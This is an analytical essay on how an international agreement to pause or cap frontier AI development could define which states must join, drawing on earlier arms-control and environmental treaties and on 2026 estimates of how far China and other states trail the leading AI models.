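# Defining a frontier state for membership in an AI restraint agreement

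## Why a restraint agreement must say which states count

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to pause, cap or slow the development of frontier AI. The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model at the frontier in 2024 can be far behind it in 2026. No restraint agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and any draft has to specify which states must join before the limits are worth accepting. A "frontier state" is one that such an agreement cannot leave out.

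The United States and China qualify on every test of AI development. The UK, the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia each do well on some tests and badly on others, so whether they qualify depends largely on which test is used.

### What the agreement would limit

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a detailed agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The agreement would limit training runs, chips and research. The halt might last decades, and they concede that the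 political will for it does not yet exist.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP (additions and multiplications), that it takes. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. The MIRI team would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and would have coalition authorities approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

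An AI chip is a processor specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Frontier developers use thousands of them at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Under the draft, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they are made, and forbid anyone from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

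Rough arithmetic shows why a ceiling that low makes sense. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a data centre with 20,000 would need about a day and a half. A country with a single large data centre could therefore undo the agreement within days, but one with only a few university machines poses little danger to it.

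The limits on research exist because better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP, which would make a cap on training runs a little less effective every year. The MIRI team would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This limit has the least to do with a country's stock of hardware, because a small group of able researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

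### Bound party, necessary party, council member

"Membership" of a restraint agreement can mean three things. A bound party is a state that has accepted the limits. A necessary party is a state that must ratify the agreement before it can take effect. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to a treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament. A council member has a vote or a veto over how the agreement is run, such as whether to move a threshold or how to respond to a suspicious inspection report.

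Iceland, for example, has cheap electricity and a cool climate, which suit data centres. If a foreign company installed 20,000 H100-equivalents there and Iceland had not accepted the limits, the company could complete a forbidden training run in a day and a half on a site that inspectors had no right to enter. Iceland therefore has to be a bound party.

Iceland must be bound by the agreement, but the limits on laboratories in California and Hangzhou should not have to wait for the Icelandic parliament to vote. Until it does, the other parties can withhold chips, which come from abroad, or put pressure on the company's home government. Nor would the agreement work better if Iceland had a veto over its thresholds.

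Scher and colleagues separate the roles similarly. They aim for worldwide participation but give only the United States and China initial seats on the Executive Council that would govern the agreement, because rules are easier to change when few states must consent.

### What an absent state could do

The most obvious danger is that a state outside the agreement develops a frontier model itself. A halt keeps the parties' models where they are while everyone else continues. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take the nearest Chinese company around six months to catch up. A halt by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would fail the same way, likely within a couple of years, once the next developer caught up. Both figures date from late 2025 and describe the time to reach today's frontier. Nobody knows how much further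 it is from there to superintelligence, as the MIRI team acknowledges. The figures also hold only if the developers behind the leader keep up their pace after it stops, which is doubtful where they depend on its chips or learn from its models.

A state with no AI developers of its own can still host foreign ones. A company barred from training large models at home could move its staff abroad, or keep them there and rent a data centre in a country without such a rule. The host state needs electricity, chips and a willingness to leave the company alone. It does not need scientific talent of its own, so a ranking of countries by the quality of their models would miss it.

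A state can also matter because it controls inputs to AI, even if it has never trained a notable model. Only a few firms can make the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make those chips, and the MIRI team's proposal to track new chips from the factory onwards relies on this concentration. A step that only a few firms or states can perform is a chokepoint. The Netherlands controls one through ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A state in that position can join an agreement and cut off countries that refuse to join, or stay out and equip them.

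Lastly, a state outside the agreement can obstruct enforcement. The MIRI draft's tools are export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting a dangerous project. Nearly all of them depend on how third countries act. A neighbour can buy chips and pass them on, and a financial centre can process the payments. Even if it had no AI industry, Russia could veto mandatory sanctions in the UN Security Council and extend its nuclear protection to a country whose data centres others want to disable.

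Negotiators cannot observe these dangers directly, so they need something they can count. Five criteria are available, and each is a proxy for one or two of the dangers.

| Criterion | What it measures | The danger it stands in for | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Months by which a state's best model trails the leading model | Developing a frontier model | The pursuer's pace may depend on the leader's |
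| Compute stock | AI chips in a state's territory, in H100-equivalents | Developing a frontier model; sheltering others | The chips may belong to a foreign company that answers to another government |
| Training-compute threshold | Whether a state has trained a model above a set number of FLOP | Developing a frontier model | It reflects past runs, so a newcomer with ample chips fails the test until its first large run |
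| Host or owner state | Where a laboratory's staff or data centres are, or whose nationals or companies control it | Sheltering others (host); developing a frontier model (owner) | Host and owner may be different states |
| Chokepoint | Control of a step in chip-making that few can perform | Supplying or denying inputs | Control lasts only until someone else masters the step |

None of the five indicators in the table measures a state's power to obstruct enforcement. That power comes from geography, alliances, a seat on the Security Council and the readiness to use them, which can't be combined into a single unit. If drafters chose the states purely from the table, they could leave out a country able to wreck the agreement, even if every figure were correct. They will have to judge that power case by case.

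### The two ways to get the list wrong

Leaving out a state that can defeat the agreement is an exclusion error. The parties then forgo products and lose their lead but gain little safety. They may even end up worse off, because the developers that stopped were the ones whose governments took the risk seriously. The harm depends a good deal on how far behind the outsider is. If it is two years behind, the parties have time to notice, bargain and apply pressure before it catches up, but if it is three months behind, they may hardly have finished setting up their inspections.

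The opposite mistake, an inclusion error, is to require a state whose absence would do no harm. Each required state can keep the agreement from taking effect by not ratifying it, and can demand concessions in return for ratifying. Suppose each required state independently has a 90% chance of ratifying within three years. With two such states, the chance that the agreement takes effect in that time is 0.9², or 81%. With ten it is 35%, and with twenty 12%. Real governments do not decide independently. Small states often follow large ones, which improves the odds, but a state that knows its signature is the last one missing can demand larger concessions, which worsens them.

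An exclusion error leaves a dangerous state out of the bound parties, while an inclusion error adds a harmless state to the necessary parties. An agreement can avoid much of both errors by binding many states but making few of them necessary. If one list defines both groups, drafters must choose which error to risk.

Starting with a few states is only a partial solution because it assumes that they can bring in the rest later. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, given the weight of the United States and China. Some would be drawn by security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and others pushed by sanctions. They also think that a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress any AI development that remained outside. Nobody has yet observed such behaviour, and the forecast looks weakest for a state that has nuclear weapons or is already used to living under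 sanctions.

As a working rule, a state is a necessary party if the others would rather have no agreement than accept limits it does not share. The United States and China would each plainly refuse limits that did not bind the other. It is much less clear whether any state would refuse limits because they did not bind Japan or the United Arab Emirates.

### Where diplomacy stands

Two diplomatic processes began in September 2026, but neither amounts to a restraint agreement. The one that includes both indispensable states has hardly any content, and the other has more content but includes neither of them.

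President Trump and President Xi met in Washington late that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. Trump immediately ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Washington calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman referred to an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. He added that Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

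Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to agree, at most, to notify each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even this would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

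By mid-November little had happened to prove him wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, and Washington had moved only days earlier to further restrict China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials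 also held the separate exchange due by November.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but those restrictions target Chinese developers and do not limit what American developers may train.

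The second process started on 21 September, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opened with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other twelve are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the UK, France, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia did not sign at the launch.

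More governments joined the Call during the autumn. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting about it, although attending did not mean signing, according to the Romanian report *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* in Cotidianul. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, the Slovak site Teraz.sk reported in *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They do not ask anyone to pause, cap or slow development, and the statement is not binding. The signatories would be an odd mixture of members for a restraint agreement. The Netherlands controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and Iceland and the Emirates could shelter large data centres, but most of the others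 could neither build a frontier model soon nor stop someone else from building one.

A smaller text, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", followed on 9 November, after President Emmanuel Macron of France convened a remote meeting. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026), but their governments did not sign. Two leading American laboratories therefore promised six foreign governments that they would allow some independent testing and shut systems down in an emergency, but the United States, the only government with direct authority over both laboratories, did not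 sign.

In the September Call, the leaders also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not say which states it would convene.

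## How earlier treaties decided which states had to join

Negotiators of earlier treaties had to specify in writing which states must join. Some used a past act as the criterion, and some wrote a closed list. Others counted shares of a total, ranked states by expertise, or named the powers at the table. The treaties took very different lengths of time to enter into force.

| Treaty | Which states counted | What counting meant | Time from adoption to legal force |
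|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Status as a nuclear-weapon state, with a veto over amendments | 20 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 listed states with nuclear reactors | Every one of them must ratify | Not in force after 30 years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | States with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals between them | Enough of them must ratify | 15 months |
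| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions between them | Enough of them must ratify | 7 years |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) | Members "most advanced" in atomic technology | A seat on the governing board | 9 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Five named powers | All must ratify, and each gets a quota of warships | 18 months |

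### A past act by a fixed date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to pass the weapons on, and all others, which promise not to acquire them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China qualified.

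The cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so by then no government could rush to qualify. If the status had stayed open, a state could have gained it by testing a bomb, which the treaty's sponsors wanted to prevent. An AI restraint agreement could create the same incentive if it gave a council vote to any state that had ever trained a model above some number of FLOP. A government that wanted a vote would then have a reason to pay for the kind of training run the agreement exists to limit.

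The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect without every nuclear-weapon state. It needed ratification by the UK, the Soviet Union and the United States, plus any forty other states. France and India abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. France and China did not join until 1992, but this did not stop the treaty from taking effect in March 1970.

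The definition fitted later events badly. India exploded a device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off, and could have joined only by renouncing nuclear weapons. It never signed, and neither did Pakistan, which tested in 1998, or Israel. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Israel probably had working weapons before the treaty opened for signature. Israel has never openly exploded one, however, so it would not have met the definition even if it had signed. North Korea did join, as a state without nuclear weapons, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

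The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, partly because one more arsenal makes the world more dangerous without making the members' promises pointless. An AI restraint agreement has less room for outsiders, because a single one could defeat it.

A fixed date would also become outdated sooner in AI. The first new state to test a nuclear device after the NPT's cut-off did so seven years later, whereas the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures Finke cites. A state with no such facility on the cut-off date could have one before most parliaments had voted on the agreement. A training run of a given size also yields a more capable model each year, so its significance changes, whereas a nuclear explosion was as good a sign of a weapons programme in 1974 as in 1964.

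### A closed list, all of whom must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. When governments negotiated it in Geneva in the mid-1990s, eight states were thought capable of testing: the five nuclear-weapon states of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that all eight join before the ban took effect, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

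Naming the eight states would have been simplest, but several of them refused to be singled out. Britain suggested defining the group as states that were on an IAEA list of countries with reactors and had no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, which would have covered exactly those eight. India, China and Israel objected. South Africa, which had given up its own weapons, disliked that the wording seemed to offer special status to states that had kept theirs.

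Negotiators therefore looked for neutral criteria that would include the eight among others, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains. A state is on the list if it meets three conditions:

- It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996. The forum had decided only the day before to admit new members, among them Israel.
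- It appeared in the IAEA's published tables of states with nuclear power reactors or research reactors.
- It formally took part in the forum's 1996 session. This condition kept Yugoslavia off the list, because many governments feared that including it would imply recognition of the government in Belgrade.

If drafters of an AI agreement used chip-making to list the states that had to join, they would face a similar problem over recognizing Taiwan, which the IAEA inspects under a separate arrangement.

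The result was a list of 44 states, including Bangladesh, Viet Nam and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Bangladesh complained that, as one of the world's poorest countries, it would have to decide based on "budgetary arithmetic".

Most delegations wanted the treaty to be able to take effect even if a required state refused to ratify it. In June 1996 the chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a way to do this. If the required states had not all ratified within five years but at least 75 states had, the treaty would take effect anyway, unless one of the 75 asked for a conference. The conference could then bring it into effect by a two-thirds vote. Russia and Britain rejected the idea outright. The final text only allows the states that have ratified to meet and discuss how to speed up the remaining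 ratifications, which some delegates called a "handwringing conference", according to the Acronym Institute. India regarded any list of required states that included it as coercion. It had already withdrawn its monitoring stations from the planned detection network, and it refused to sign.

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified the treaty by September 2026, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires had not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have only signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A required state that stays out can also give others an excuse to withdraw. When Russia's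 parliament voted to revoke ratification, its chairman pointed out that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

The length of the list only partly explains the treaty's failure. A list of just the eight states it was built to include would have failed too, because only Britain and France among them are still ratified parties. Of the other 36 states, 33 have ratified. The longer list would matter more if the large powers changed their minds, since Egypt or Iran, neither of which has a nuclear weapon, could still block the treaty alone.

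The reactor criterion also had the advantage of putting North Korea on the list ten years before its first nuclear test, which the eight names would not have done. North Korea is the only state known to have tested in this century. Reactors indicate what a state might become able to do, as a count of chips would for AI. A record of past training runs would show only what a state has already done, like the past tests in the NPT's definition.

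The test ban has achieved a good deal without legal force. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than a dozen in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times. The treaty does not explain all of the decline, because the United States, Russia and Britain had each stopped testing before it opened for signature. But its detection network is largely running, and at the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations. These detect ground tremors, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive traces, so a government that tests a bomb can expect other countries to find out, whether or not it has joined the treaty. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

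A long wait for the last ratification would do more damage to an AI agreement than it has done to the test ban, because compliance would be much harder to check in the meantime. A large data centre is hard to hide because it draws so much power, but its power use does not reliably show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Companies do not reliably publish the size of their training runs either, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some notable models. They think inspectors will probably need continuing physical access to the chips, which few governments would grant under a treaty with no legal force.

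### A share of the total

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Any combination of states that reached the total was enough, so the drafters didn't need to name particular states. The protocol took effect as planned on 1 January 1989, before China or India had joined. Both consumed little at the time and joined in the early 1990s, after the richer parties had agreed to help pay for substitutes.

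The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar two-part rule, set out in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. At least 55 states had to ratify before the protocol could take effect, including enough industrialised states to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Under a 55% rule, states can block a treaty only if they hold more than 45% of the total between them. The United States had about 36% of the emissions and Russia 17%, so neither could block Kyoto alone. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining states had at most 64%, or 47% without Russia, which gave Russia a veto that nobody had intended. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, ninety days after Russia delivered its ratification, by which time it had 128 parties, as UN News'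 *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported. The total still depended on Russia years later. In December 2007 the ratifying states accounted for 61.6% of 1990 emissions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*, and would have accounted for under 45% without Russia.

A share rule can therefore make some states necessary without naming them. To find them, drafters have to check whether the other states can still reach the required total if one large state stays out, then repeat the check for each pair of large states. Under Kyoto's figures, the total could be reached if either the United States or Russia stayed out, but not if both did.

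A second weakness is that the parties can reach the total without a state that matters greatly. Kyoto took effect without the largest industrialised emitter. Its total made the problem worse because it included only industrialised states' 1990 emissions, which left out China's. China became the world's largest emitter in 2007, two years after the protocol took effect, and had no obligation under it to cut emissions.

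A share rule suits ozone-depleting chemicals better than frontier AI. A tonne of such a chemical does about the same damage wherever it escapes, so parties with two-thirds of consumption can deal with roughly two-thirds of the problem. But one large data centre, with a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips, could complete a forbidden run within days. A coalition with 95% of the chips might therefore bear 95% of the burden of restraint and get little of the benefit. Meeting the required share could show that enough states had joined to make the agreement worth starting, but not that the absent ones were harmless. The rule would also have to name the United States and China separately, unless the required share were too high to reach if either stayed out.

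### A ranking by expertise

The IAEA is open to nearly every state, but its statute uses a technology test to choose the governing board. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (chiefly uranium and thorium). It then adds the most advanced member from each region that has no state among the ten.

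The IAEA's board chooses the "most advanced" states again every year, so it can follow the technology without a treaty amendment. The NPT's cutoff date and the CTBT's list don't allow this. But the IAEA statute gives no measure of "most advanced", so the board has to use its judgement, which can be political. In 1977 it gave the seat for Africa to Egypt instead of South Africa because of opposition to apartheid, although South Africa was a leading uranium producer and had the continent's most developed nuclear industry.

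An IAEA board seat also gives an NPT party a veto over amendments to that treaty. According to UNODA, an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that is on the board when the proposal circulates. The list of nuclear-weapon states is fixed, but the other states with a veto change with the board's membership.

The CTBT's negotiators tried to make the ranking less arbitrary. States with nuclear weapons wanted guaranteed seats on its Executive Council, while Japan and the non-aligned countries rejected permanent seats for anyone. Under the compromise, the council has 51 seats divided among six regions. Each region fills at least a third of its seats based on nuclear capabilities "as determined by international data", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' text of the treaty. Regions may also weigh how many monitoring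 stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring, and its contribution to the budget. With each region's third rounded up, at least 20 of the 51 seats are filled this way. One seat in each region rotates by alphabetical order, and the rest are filled by rotation or election. The council has never met because the treaty is not in force, so the formula is untested.

A ranking looks well suited to choosing council members for an AI agreement. The reference to source materials is a precedent for giving seats to states that supply the technology as well as those that develop it, which would help a country that controls a chokepoint in chip-making but has no frontier laboratory. Scher and colleagues allow for this, as they expect their Executive Council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development".

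A ranking would be a poor way to choose which states must join. If a board misjudges which of two states is more advanced, one loses a seat for a year and the agency carries on. But if a treaty could take effect only after the ten most advanced states ratified it, any government could dispute the ranking and claim that the treaty had no legal force. The IAEA statute instead required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the UK and the United States, so no single government could prevent the agency from starting work. A three-of-five rule would not be enough for the United States and China, since an AI agreement needs both, but it could cover a second tier of states that matter more collectively than individually.

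### Naming the powers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed its members by name and set no test for membership. The members were the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, which had the fleets that mattered. The treaty allotted tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67, which gave 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Germany was absent because the Treaty of Versailles already restricted its navy. Soviet Russia had little usable fleet and was not invited.

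Finke counts the treaty as a relative success among agreements to limit weapons, although several parties broke it in spirit or outright. Any party could end it for everyone after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 after failing to get equality with the United States and Britain, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

Naming the members works well when nobody disputes who belongs on the list, as with the United States and China today, and it saves months of argument over definitions. The quotas are harder to copy. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so each navy could estimate the others' tonnage fairly well. AI chips are small and easy to move, and counting them does not show how their owner is using them. A ratio also formally ranks the parties. If a restraint agreement fixed China's computing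 capacity at three-fifths of America's, China would object as Japan did, and would probably be less willing to accept it.

The Washington and non-proliferation treaties also differ in what happens when a member leaves. The naval limits ended for all five powers after one gave notice, whereas the NPT continued after North Korea announced its withdrawal. An AI agreement could combine these rules, so that its limits would end for everyone if the United States or China withdrew but stay in force if any other state left.

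## How far a state's best model trails the leader

Capability lag is the number of months by which a state's best AI model trails the leading model. Of the five criteria, it comes closest to measuring whether an outsider could soon develop a frontier model. Drafters could write it into a treaty in one line, for example by requiring every state less than 24 months behind the leader to join. Someone would then have to put all the models on one scale, convert differences on that scale into months, and justify the 24-month cutoff.

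The scale usually comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

### Three ways to count the months

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. The model scores 150.85 in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate how far it trailed the leader on its release date.

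- **Look back from the laggard's score.** The first leading model to reach 150.85 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. That puts GLM-5.1 4.6 months behind.
- **Pick a leading model and wait for the laggard to match it.** GPT-5 took the lead on 7 August 2025, and GLM-5.1 was the first Chinese model to beat it. That gives eight months.
- **Measure the distance between trend lines.** Epoch's line through the successive leaders stood at about 159.5 that day, 8.7 points above GLM-5.1, and it rises by 14 points a year. That gives 7.4 months. With enough models, an analyst can fit a second line through the laggard's best ones and use it in place of a single score.

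The results differ because the leading score rises in jumps. GPT-5 and the closely related GPT-5 Pro held the lead for more than three months with almost the same score. Looking back measures the lag from the end of that plateau, while waiting for a match measures it from the beginning. Waiting for a match also gives no result until the lagging state catches up, so it can't be used for a state that has never matched a recent leader.

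The trend-line method comes down to a division:

lag in years = gap in points ÷ the leader's pace in points per year

At 14 points a year, a 20-point gap is a lag of about 17 months (20 ÷ 14 years). Epoch found that pace only from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model improved by six points a year, and at that pace the same gap would be 40 months. A treaty that used this method would have to specify whose pace counts, and over which years.

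Trend lines are probably still the best choice for a treaty, because the other two methods depend heavily on release dates. When the lag is measured by looking back from a score, it grows by a day every day until the laggard releases a better model, and then it drops. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 4.4 months behind when it was released in July 2026 and 5.9 months behind by 1 September, although the model had not changed.

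### Why estimates of China's lag disagree

To compare the United States and China, Epoch took the best Chinese score on each day and counted the time since an American model first beat it by more than one point. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025. It was never below four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Every leading model in the period was American.

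The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure by a different method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In CAISI's method, model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 points on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about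 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving it.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The report uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those in chess. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

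The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any predictions. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford reports that the best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is a lag of about five months. Most of the apparent conflict with Epoch and CAISI disappears once all three estimates use the same unit.

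The estimated gap depends partly on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own report, using benchmarks the company selected, made V4 Pro look comparable to American models about two months old. CAISI added tests that developers could not have practised on. On one of these, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public science test, the scores were 90% and 96%.

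Testing only one of a country's leading models can also overstate its lag by several months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and has a slightly higher score in Epoch's September data. Measured back from each model's score on its release date, the lag is 5.1 months for Kimi K2.6 and 8.6 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A country can also be level with the leader in one skill and well behind in another. On its release, Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although CAISI estimated the model's cyber skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese models performed about as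 well on cyber tasks as leading models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the institute's analysis quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). An agreement aimed mainly at cyberattacks might therefore need a different measure from one aimed at superintelligence.

The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). This is another percentage that has not been converted into months. By late November, the best Chinese model had 47 points against the leader's 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the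 new ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the lag might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

Most 2026 estimates given in months put China's best model four to nine months behind the leader. That uncertainty would affect whether China counts as a frontier state for a six-month pause, but any plausible cut-off for a longer pause would include China.

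### The states behind China

The states further back are harder to measure because evaluators test fewer of their models. Epoch's September data include a French model from 2026 but nothing recent from the United Arab Emirates, and no Korean, Japanese, Canadian, Indian or Russian models. The best evidence for South Korea is a set of Artificial Analysis scores from August 2026, reported in Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?*. Two Korean models, Motif Technology's Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, scored 47 and 42 respectively. These were the two highest scores outside the United States and China, so apart from those two countries and South Korea, no country had a model that scored above 42.

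| State | Best-scoring model | Epoch index, September 2026 data | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (for comparison) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | Above South Korea | About 6 months |
| South Korea | Motif 3, 2026 | No score | 47 | Probably 6 to 17 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 | At most 42 | 17 to 20 months |
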